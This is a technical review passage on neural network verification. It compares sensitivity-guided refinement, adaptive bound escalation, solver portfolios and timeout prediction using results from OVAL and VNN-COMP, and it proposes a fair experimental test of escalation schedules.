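*Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) presents a method that predicts where extra precision would help, but not whether a query needs it. The method encloses each neuron's activation function in a polynomial plus an error term. Every polynomial starts as a straight line. If the resulting bound fails, the method raises the degree of the polynomials in one layer and tries again.

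To choose the layer, it scores each neuron by

approximation error × sensitivity,

where sensitivity measures how strongly a small change in the neuron affects the network's outputs. Backpropagation from a random input in the region gives this value. A neuron with an error of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.1 scores 0.05, while one with an error of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 2 scores 0.2. The second neuron's smaller error does more damage. Clip-and-Verify ranks neurons by a similar product, the looseness of the triangle times its effect on the margin.

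Ladner and Althoff compared this score with five alternatives on random sigmoid networks, ten for each depth. On the shallowest networks, which had four layers (counting linear and activation layers separately), the score gave the tightest output set in only one of the ten cases, and random scores did better. On networks with eight or more layers, it gave the tightest set in at least eight of the ten. Sensitivity helps more in deep networks because an early error can shrink or grow considerably before it reaches the output.

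Refining a whole layer usually worked better than refining selected neurons. The highest polynomial degree in a layer determines how many terms the whole layer needs, so once one neuron has a higher degree, raising the others to the same degree adds little computation.

The paper reports speedups of up to a thousand times, but the baseline is a naive method that refines every neuron and does not reuse ranges from earlier attempts. The sensitivity score accounts for only part of the speedup.

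The method also helped verify a neural controller for a quadrotor. Straight-line approximations left the property undecided after 15 seconds. Refining only the first activation layer proved it in 296 seconds. The method chose the polynomial degrees once and reused them at every time step. But it never splits the input region, and it uses the scores only after the straight-line bound has failed.

### Gradient steps as an adjustable budget

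*Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) applies an adjustable bound to ordinary computer programs. Abstract interpretation analyses a program by tracking sets of possible values. Interval and zonotope analyses of neural networks are examples. The paper's framework, AbsEvolve, computes bounds using multipliers. It starts the multipliers at zero, which gives the interval result, and then improves them by gradient steps.

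In one of their examples, x is at most 10, y is between 1 and 11, and x − y is at most −1. The program then replaces x with x − y. To limit the new x from above, the analysis needs a lower bound on y − x. Intervals ignore the last condition and give 1 − 10 = −9. Adding that condition with a multiplier λ between 0 and 1 gives

y − x ≥ −9 + 10λ.

At λ = 1, the bound is 1, so the new x is at most −1. If the goal is only to prove that the new x is at most 0, λ = 0.9 is enough. AbsEvolve can use an objective that stops rewarding improvements once the bound reaches such a target.

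AbsEvolve closely resembles dual iteration, but it does not adapt its effort automatically. The user sets how many gradient steps it runs at each assignment or merged block of assignments. The user can change this number between queries, but AbsEvolve does not predict a suitable number from the query's features, and it has no branch-and-bound subproblems to choose between. Gomber and colleagues tested it on 57 programs with nonlinear arithmetic, where it reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods. Those programs were not neural networks, so the result is weak evidence of a similar speedup in neural network verifiers.

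### Choosing a solver for the whole query

One can also make this decision once per query, by choosing a verifier or its settings. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers and found that none was best throughout. Of 2,500 queries for MNIST networks with ReLUs, β-CROWN solved 2,247 and BaDNB 1,188. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN solved 1,828 and BaDNB 2,332.

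A selector could make good use of this difference even if its only input were the dataset. But bounds explain only part of the difference. BaDNB never timed out on those MNIST queries; it failed on the other 1,312 because of unsupported network structures or other technical errors. Checking a network's layer types would help avoid such failures, but it would not predict how tight a bound the query needs.

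The size of the allowed pixel change is a more relevant feature. On MNIST networks, the verifier Marabou solved far fewer queries than most of its competitors when the changes were small, but was competitive when they were large.

Running several tools in parallel avoids having to predict which bound a subproblem needs. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier Neurify solved 915 queries and the verifier VeriNet solved 841. With half the time each, they solved 963 between them.

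*Speeding up Neural Network Robustness Verification via Algorithm Configuration* (König, Hoos and van Rijn, 2022) used a portfolio of differently configured integer-programming solvers. A single configuration was not enough because it could solve one query 500 times faster than the default but time out on another that the default could solve (König, 2025, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*). On one MNIST benchmark, the portfolio reduced average processor time by a factor of 4.7 for Tjeng and colleagues' verifier and 10.3 for another verifier, Venus. These averages exclude queries that none of the baseline methods could solve.

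Building a portfolio took 192 hours of training, plus validation. König ran all the configurations in parallel instead of selecting one from the query's features, because a selector would need a lot of training data and could pick a poor configuration.

Kareem's master's thesis from the same research group, *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (2023), tested such a selector and found no improvement. Features of the integer program did not predict running time well enough to identify the best configuration, but they did predict whether a counterexample existed, with 98% accuracy excluding timeouts. Features that predict whether a property is true may therefore be of little use for choosing the fastest way to prove it.

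### Predicting timeouts during the search

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, use learned predictions inside branch and bound to decide when to give up on a query, rather than which bound to use. Every 10 seconds, a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, predicts whether the query will reach its 600-second limit. If the forest's confidence in a timeout exceeds 99%, the verifier stops and returns "unknown".

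Some of the features describe the query before splitting, such as the number of unstable neurons, the lowest margin an attack found, and the root's bound before and after optimisation. Others track the search, such as the tree's depth, the share of branches already verified, and the time the last GPU batch took.

On average, the classifier flagged 84% of the queries that would have timed out and 5% of those the verifier could have solved. Total running time fell by 64%. For α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, it fell from 24.7 to 4.9 GPU hours, and the verifier solved 360 queries instead of 361.

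The same features could help choose a bound. The root's improvement under optimisation directly measures Δ, the extra tightness, and the share of verified branches indicates how well splitting is working. Kaulen and colleagues suggested algorithm selection as a future use but tested only early termination. Of these systems, only Charon learns which bound to use on each subproblem, and it predates the optimised linear bounds that GPU verifiers now use.

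### Training data, transfer and prediction time

Each CIFAR-100 classifier was trained on about 400 queries, which took α,β-CROWN around 20 GPU hours to run in full. Early termination then saved about 0.04 GPU hours per query, so it would take roughly 500 new queries to recover those 20 hours. If the user needed answers to the training queries anyway, early termination saves time from the first new query.

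Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each verifier and benchmark, so their results do not show whether a classifier would work on a new network. Charon's policy did run on new networks, but its margin and gradient features depend on the scale of the network's output, as the old fixed thresholds for escalation did. The distance to x* also tends to grow with the number of inputs. The distance from the centre of a region to a corner is √n half-widths for n inputs, which is about 2.2 for five inputs and 28 for an MNIST image. Ratios such as the margin divided by the product of gradient and width might transfer better.

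Prediction also takes time. Charon's weighted sums take almost no time to compute, but the features require an attack on every subproblem, which could easily take longer than a one-pass linear bound. The attack is still useful because it may find a counterexample. A predictor has less time to run on a GPU. Xu and colleagues' verifier averaged about 4.6 milliseconds per subproblem on easy queries, so a 5-millisecond predictor would roughly double the running time unless it scored many subproblems at once. The verifier would also have to split each batch by the chosen bound, and the smaller batches might leave part of the GPU idle.

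### A needless tight bound and a missed one

With r = 10, using the tight bound where the cheap one would have worked wastes a fixed 9 units of time. The verifier has to split the subproblem if it uses the cheap bound where only the tight one would have worked, and the loss then depends on the predictions for the resulting subproblems.

If the predictor selects the tight bound for both children, the total is 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 units instead of 10. The extra 11 units are close to the loss from the opposite mistake. But if the predictor keeps selecting the fast bound throughout a subtree of 127 subproblems, the total is 127 units.

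Suppose each miss has probability m, independently of the others, and the cheap bound never succeeds. The expected time C to close the subproblem then satisfies

C = (1 − m) × r + m × (1 + 2C),

which gives C = (r − m(r − 1))/(1 − 2m) when m is below ½. With r = 10, C is 13.7 units at a miss rate of 20% and 32 at 40%. It grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%, because each miss creates two more subproblems that need a correct prediction.

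In practice, the policy's errors are unlikely to be independent. A child subproblem usually resembles its parent, so a policy that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the other. A verifier could guard against repeated errors by computing a tight bound after the looser one fails a few times in a row, whatever the policy predicts.

### Why the proofs stay sound

A wrong prediction cannot make the verifier prove a false property, because it only determines which bound the verifier computes. Every bound it can choose is valid, and it still needs a positive one to close the subproblem. If Charon chooses intervals where it needed zonotopes, the interval bound is negative and the subproblem stays open. A badly placed split is also safe, because the two parts still cover the whole region. Charon is therefore sound with any learned weights.

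Charon could run forever if its policy kept cutting off ever thinner slices, so it moves any cut that falls on the region's edge slightly inward. Anderson and colleagues prove that Charon terminates if every split produces two parts that are each smaller than the original region by at least a fixed factor, and if the computed output set shrinks in proportion to the region. The proof also relies on the tolerance δ, which allows Charon to report a counterexample whose margin is slightly positive.

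A verifier that replaced the bound with a prediction would no longer be sound. Kareem's classifier is wrong on about one query in fifty, and some of those errors could be false claims of robustness. The timeout classifier can't make false claims because it can only end a run with "unknown", but it can stop runs that would have produced an answer. On one MNIST network, α,β-CROWN solved 969 queries with early termination and 979 without it.

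## What controlled comparisons show about the gains

A verifier that escalates can save time because its tighter bound closes subproblems that the quicker, looser bound leaves open, and because its schedule avoids computing the tight bound where the loose one is enough. A researcher needs three runs of the same search to separate these gains: one with the loose bound throughout, one with the tight bound throughout, and one that switches. The difference in time between the two fixed runs is the value of the tighter bound, and the difference between the switching run and the faster fixed run is the value of the schedule.

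Published comparisons often lack one of these runs. The most useful measurements come from the Oxford group that designed the BaDNB and stratified rules, and nearly all use the OVAL benchmark.

### The OVAL benchmark

OVAL has three adversarially trained convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images: Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (6,756). Each network comes with 100 properties. A property consists of an image, a randomly chosen wrong label and a limit on the pixel changes. The verifier has an hour per property to prove that the correct label outscores the wrong one for every change within the limit.

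The limit on pixel changes differs from image to image. Lu and Kumar, who created the underlying dataset, used binary search to set each limit so that the query was suitably hard for BaBSR, the linear-programming verifier. De Palma and colleagues point out that OVAL therefore excludes queries that are easy for every method and queries that almost no method can solve.

A timeout counts as the full 3,600 seconds. With 100 properties per network, each timeout adds 36 seconds to the average, so a few timeouts can make up most of the reported average.

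All the OVAL timings here are from 2021. The dual solvers ran on a single Titan Xp GPU and Gurobi on six processor cores. Current hardware would change the absolute times and probably some of the ratios, because a faster GPU speeds up methods that can use its full capacity more than others.

### Tighter bounds in the same search

De Palma and colleagues used OVAL for the comparison described earlier, in which BaBSR ran with one-pass bounds, the proximal dual solver or exact Gurobi solutions. BaBSR was fastest with the proximal solver on all three networks and slowest with one-pass bounds.

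The table gives the average number of subproblems per query and the average time per subproblem, which is the average running time divided by that number:

| Bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass | 725,628, 3.3 ms | 736,415, 4.1 ms | 382,353, 5.4 ms |
| Proximal | 166,478, 4.9 ms | 80,704, 6.2 ms | 18,140, 11.4 ms |
| Gurobi | 7,014, 193 ms | 2,737, 452 ms | 848, 923 ms |

Replacing one-pass bounds with the proximal solver reduced the number of subproblems by factors of 4.4, 9.1 and 21. The true reductions must be larger, since most of the one-pass searches timed out. The time per subproblem rose by factors of only 1.5, 1.5 and 2.1.

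That rise is surprisingly small, given that 100 iterations of a dual solver take far longer than one backward pass. This is probably because BaBSR also recomputes neuron ranges after every split, whichever bound it uses for the output, and this shared work makes the relative difference in total time much smaller. An escalation rule depends on the overhead ratio for the whole step, so a ratio measured on the bounds alone could be much too high.

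Gurobi's exact solutions reduced the number of subproblems by a further factor of 21 to 30, but each subproblem took 40 to 81 times as long, partly because Gurobi ran on a CPU instead of a GPU.

The same experiment included two other dual solvers, which better show how small differences in tightness affect running time. With roughly equal time per bound, the average running times of the fastest and slowest of the three differed by 4% on Base, 22% on Wide and 20% on Deep. So the large gain came from replacing one-pass bounds with an iterative solver, and the choice of solver mattered much less.

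Tighter relaxations also help without a GPU. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* reports a run in which Gurobi solves the triangle program first and adds one tighter constraint per neuron on hard subproblems. The average time was 30% lower on Base and 38% lower on Wide than in the Gurobi run above, which used the same type of processor. On Deep, the average time was 2% higher, but timeouts fell from 7% to 2%.

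### The schedule against its own tight bound

The same paper includes all three runs needed to isolate the schedule. The cheap bound comes from 180 iterations of Big-M, a dual solver for the triangle relaxation, and the tight one from 100 iterations of Active Set. The switching run uses the stratified rule. All three ran inside BaBSR on the same GPU with the same batch sizes. The table gives average time, average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts:

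| Bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M only | 827 s, 68,582, 19% | 534 s, 35,877, 12% | 253 s, 9,347, 4% |
| Active Set only | 422 s, 9,472, 7% | 170 s, 1,873, 3% | 227 s, 2,302, 2% |
| Big-M and Active Set | 415 s, 10,449, 7% | 163 s, 2,402, 3% | 200 s, 2,710, 2% |

Replacing Big-M with Active Set throughout cut the average time by 49% on Base, 68% on Wide and 10% on Deep. Adding the schedule cut the remaining time by 2%, 4% and 12%. The tighter bound accounted for about 98% of the total saving on Base and Wide. On Deep, the bound saved 26 seconds and the schedule saved 28.

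Timeouts make the schedule look less useful than it was. On Base, seven timeouts account for 252 seconds of each average, and a schedule can reduce that only by solving one of the queries that timed out. If the same queries timed out in both runs, the schedule saved 4%, 11% and 18% of the time on the others. But the differences on Base and Wide are only about 7 seconds each, and ordinary variation between runs might explain them.

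Switching probably saved little because the verifier still used Active Set on most subproblems. On Base, Wide and Deep respectively, the average time per subproblem was 12, 15 and 27 milliseconds with Big-M, 45, 91 and 99 with Active Set, and 40, 68 and 74 with switching. If each bound takes the same time in the mixed run as it does alone, the verifier used Active Set on roughly 85% of the subproblems on Base, 70% on Wide and 65% on Deep. These shares are rough, because the queries with the largest trees dominate the averages. Switching saved the most on Deep, where the verifier could use Big-M most often.

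### BaDNB's adaptive iterations

BaDNB changes several things about BaBSR, and De Palma and colleagues timed them one after another. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it, except that the fourth row computes the neuron ranges less often than the third:

| Version | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 809 s | 499 s | 207 s |
| New splitting rule | 527 s | 246 s | 31 s |
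| Neuron ranges from CROWN | 385 s | 248 s | 18 s |
| Ranges computed only at the root | 329 s | 230 s | 11.4 s |
| Adaptive iterations (BaDNB) | 309 s | 166 s | 10.5 s |

The adaptive iterations reduced the average time by 6% on Base, 28% on Wide and 8% on Deep. On Wide, the fixed version took 39% longer than the adaptive one, which is equivalent to a 28% reduction, although the paper describes it as a 40% reduction.

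Two properties account for all of that 28% reduction. The fixed version timed out on six Wide properties, which contributed 216 seconds of its 230-second average. The adaptive version timed out on four, which contributed 144 seconds of its 166-second average. The remaining properties contributed 14 seconds to the fixed version's average and 22 to the adaptive version's. Those 22 seconds include two hard properties that the fixed version presumably never finished, so the figures don't show which version was faster on the rest.

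The Base result is better evidence, even though its headline figure is smaller. Each version timed out on seven properties. If these were the same seven, the time for the other properties fell 26%, from 77 to 57 seconds.

Neither result isolates the effect of the schedule, because no run used more iterations from the start. On Base, the adaptive version visited 2.5 times fewer subproblems and took 2.4 times as long on each, so it must have spent much of the search on the higher iteration settings. A fixed version with more iterations might have done just as well. Batch size may also have differed between the runs, since it ranged from 100 to 1,600 across experiments, and a larger batch usually takes less GPU time per subproblem.

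Other design choices had larger effects. Between the first row and the last, the new splitting rule accounts for 56% of the saving on Base, 76% on Wide and 89% on Deep, while the adaptive iterations account for 4%, 19% and less than 1%. The order of the experiments somewhat favours the splitting rule, which came first, when there was the most time left to save. But if a paper changed the splitting rule and the schedule together, gains that came mostly from the splitting rule could easily be attributed to the schedule.

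The group also tested BaDNB on two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, where it was faster than all the other verifiers in the comparison. The group did not run a version with fixed iterations on these networks, so the effect of adaptive iterations on larger networks is unknown.

### How much tightness is too much

Active Set can run for longer than 100 iterations, which tightens its bound further. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* compares three settings, each combined with Big-M through the stratified rule:

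| Active Set iterations | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 s, 10,449 | 163 s, 2,402 | 200 s, 2,710 |
| 600 | 360 s, 4,806 | 181 s, 1,404 | 148 s, 1,062 |
| 1,650 | 463 s, 7,485 | 286 s, 1,635 | 251 s, 1,119 |

Increasing the iterations from 100 to 600 cut the number of subproblems by about half on Base, 42% on Wide and 61% on Deep. The average time fell by 13% on Base and 26% on Deep but rose by 11% on Wide. Base and Deep each had one fewer timeout, which accounts for up to 36 of the 55 seconds saved on Base and up to 36 of the 52 saved on Deep. According to the paper, 600 iterations sped up the harder properties and slowed down the easier ones. A verifier with a third level could use 100 iterations first and 600 only where those failed, but the stratified rule chooses between only two bounds.

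Average time on the three networks was 29%, 58% and 69% higher at 1,650 iterations than at 600. The number of subproblems was also higher, although a tighter bound should need fewer. The schedule may be responsible, because a higher overhead ratio makes the stratified rule escalate less often, so it probably left more subproblems to Big-M. If so, using 1,650 iterations on every subproblem would have been even slower.

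The rule doesn't always prevent escalation from slowing verification. The paper also tested Saddle Point, a solver for the same tight relaxation that needs less memory but gives weaker bounds when it runs for a short time. On Deep, Big-M combined with 1,000 iterations of Saddle Point took 541 seconds on average and timed out on 7% of the properties, compared with 253 seconds and 4% for Big-M alone. Errors in the rule's estimates of the overhead ratio or the extra tightness could have caused the slowdown.

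On Wide, the same combination took 417 seconds, which was faster than Big-M alone (534 seconds) but far slower than with Active Set (163 seconds). The quality of the tight bound therefore mattered more there than the choice of when to use it.

### The missing easy queries

OVAL leaves out the queries that gain most from starting with a fast bound. When that bound resolves a query at the root, a verifier that starts with it finishes sooner by the full overhead ratio. The stratified run kept some of Big-M's speed on the easier OVAL properties, but even these needed a search.

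How much this matters depends on the mix of easy and hard queries. Suppose an easy query takes 1 second with the cheap bound first and 4 seconds with the tight bound. Adding 100 easy queries to the 100 Wide properties would raise the schedule's saving in total time from 4% to only 5.6%, because the hard queries still take nearly all the time. Adding 9,900, as there might be in a test set of 10,000 images, would raise the saving to 54%.

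Both totals assume that the verifier stops as soon as the cheap bound is positive. If an implementation of the stratified rule computed the tight bound at the root before checking the cheap one, it would lose the saving on these queries.

### Where staged verifiers place in VNN-COMP

The annual competition tests whole verifiers on a much wider range of networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, and Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 in 2026. Several of them try faster methods before slower ones:

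| Tool | Order of methods | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Instances solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Attack, linear bounds, branch and bound with cuts | 1 | 1 | 3,164 |
| NNV | Sampling, two approximate analyses, exact analysis | 5 | 5 | 1,991 |
| SuperSimple | Attack, one-pass bound, optimised bound | did not enter | 9 | 1,551 |
| nnenum | Zonotopes, star sets, splitting | 6 | 11 | 1,378 |

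Staged tools rank near the top, in the middle and near the bottom, so running methods in a fixed order isn't enough to make a verifier competitive. Even though SuperSimple never splits, it placed above nnenum in 2026.

The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak's group wrote in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming, optimised slopes and a GPU search, and it solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. The same group's nnenum uses several of the same kinds of bound but solved fewer than half as many instances as Vibecheck. It ran on a machine without a GPU and took part in 13 benchmarks to Vibecheck's 25, so the order of bounds is only one of many differences between the two tools.

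### Why competition scores cannot isolate the schedule

Competition scores don't reflect most of what a schedule does. Neither competition gave a bonus for speed, so a tool that proves a property in one second gets the same 10 points as one that needs the whole time limit. Active Set would get identical scores on OVAL with and without the schedule, because both runs had the same number of timeouts. A schedule can raise a score only by solving queries that would otherwise time out. It might do this more often on the many benchmarks with limits of about 100 seconds than it did on OVAL, where the limit was one hour.

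Wrong answers also affect the ranking, because each one loses a tool 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum had 58. These penalties have nothing to do with how either tool chooses its bounds.

The competition then rescales each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points. The cersyve benchmark (safety certificates for controllers) has 12 instances and safeNLP (text classifiers) has 1,080, so one cersyve instance is worth up to 90 times as much as one safeNLP instance. A schedule that saves time on thousands of easy instances can therefore add less to a tool's score than one that solves a few more instances in a small benchmark.

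Like OVAL, several other benchmarks leave out easy queries. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and vision-transformer sets and filtered out instances that CROWN, or a similar method for transformers, could already verify. On these sets, a first step with one-pass bounds is almost certain to fail on the properties that are true. A tool could skip that step and lose little, but this is weak evidence about the step's value in ordinary use.

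Competitors choose their own settings and hardware. α,β-CROWN uses different configurations for different benchmarks, while the NeuralSAT team runs its tool without tuning. The machines all cost the same to rent, but one has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and another has 32 cores and a GPU. SuperSimple uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN but ran on the machine without a GPU, so the gap of 1,438 proofs between them reflects hardware as well as branch and bound.

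Comparing one tool across years has a similar problem. α,β-CROWN's developers added clipping for 2025 and report that it can cut running time by over half when verifying stability proofs for controllers. A better result that year could come from clipping, changes to the benchmarks or new settings.

Overall rankings also don't show which queries each tool solves. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* points out that nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, but that each solved many instances the other did not. Two tools with equal scores may have bounds that suit quite different queries.

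### A fair test of the schedule

A fair test would use one program and change only the rule that selects the bound. The hardware, batch size, initial attack, time limit and method for computing neuron ranges should be the same in every run. A splitting rule that uses multipliers from the bound, as MN-BaB's does, makes the comparison harder to interpret because a tighter bound also changes the splits. BaDNB's splitting rule avoids this because it scores candidates with one-pass bounds, whichever bound the search uses for the output.

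The test needs at least these runs:

- **Fixed cheap:** the cheap bound on every subproblem.
- **Fixed tight:** the tight bound on every subproblem, at several iteration counts.
- **Adaptive:** the escalation rule, choosing between the same bounds.
- **Random:** the tight bound on randomly chosen subproblems, as often as the adaptive run used it.

A comparison needs several fixed tight settings because an adaptive rule can look good against a badly chosen one. On Deep, 1,650 Active Set iterations took 69% longer than 600, a larger difference than any saving from the schedule in the three-run comparison. The researchers should choose the best fixed setting and tune the adaptive rule on the same queries, separate from those used for the final test.

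A run that chooses subproblems at random would show whether the rule helps by selecting the right subproblems or only by computing a useful number of tight bounds. The second explanation is a real possibility, because randomly chosen neurons did as well as carefully selected ones on most of the networks in Marabou's test of joint constraints.

The queries should range from very easy to very hard. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark in the 2026 competition is a possible model. Konstantin Kaulen grouped the 60,000 queries from his α,β-CROWN runs on six networks by running time: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timeouts. The benchmark takes two properties per network from each of the first two groups and three from each of the other two, for a total of 60.

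This sampling covers every level of difficulty, but the results need reweighting. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark and only 5% of the original queries, so an unweighted average would exaggerate the value of tight bounds for someone verifying a whole test set.

The groups also depend on the verifier that defined them. Some queries probably timed out because α,β-CROWN's settings happened to suit them badly, and almost any different schedule would look better on those queries. OVAL has the same weakness, since its creators tuned the difficulty with BaBSR. Sorting the queries with an unrelated verifier would be more neutral.

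Another competition benchmark, Relusplitter, could control difficulty more directly. Its program rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. Running every schedule on both versions would show how the best time to escalate changes while the property stays the same.

A comparison should include some false properties, which the stratified rule's main test did not. When a property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample before a tight bound has saved as much time as it took to compute.

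The results should include the number of queries solved and the time for each query, as well as the average. Counting a timeout as a full hour gives too much weight to queries near the limit. With 100 queries, one query crossing the limit can change the average by up to 36 seconds, about five times what the schedule saved on Base or Wide. Comparing the runs query by query, with several repeats of each, would show whether a saving that small is real.
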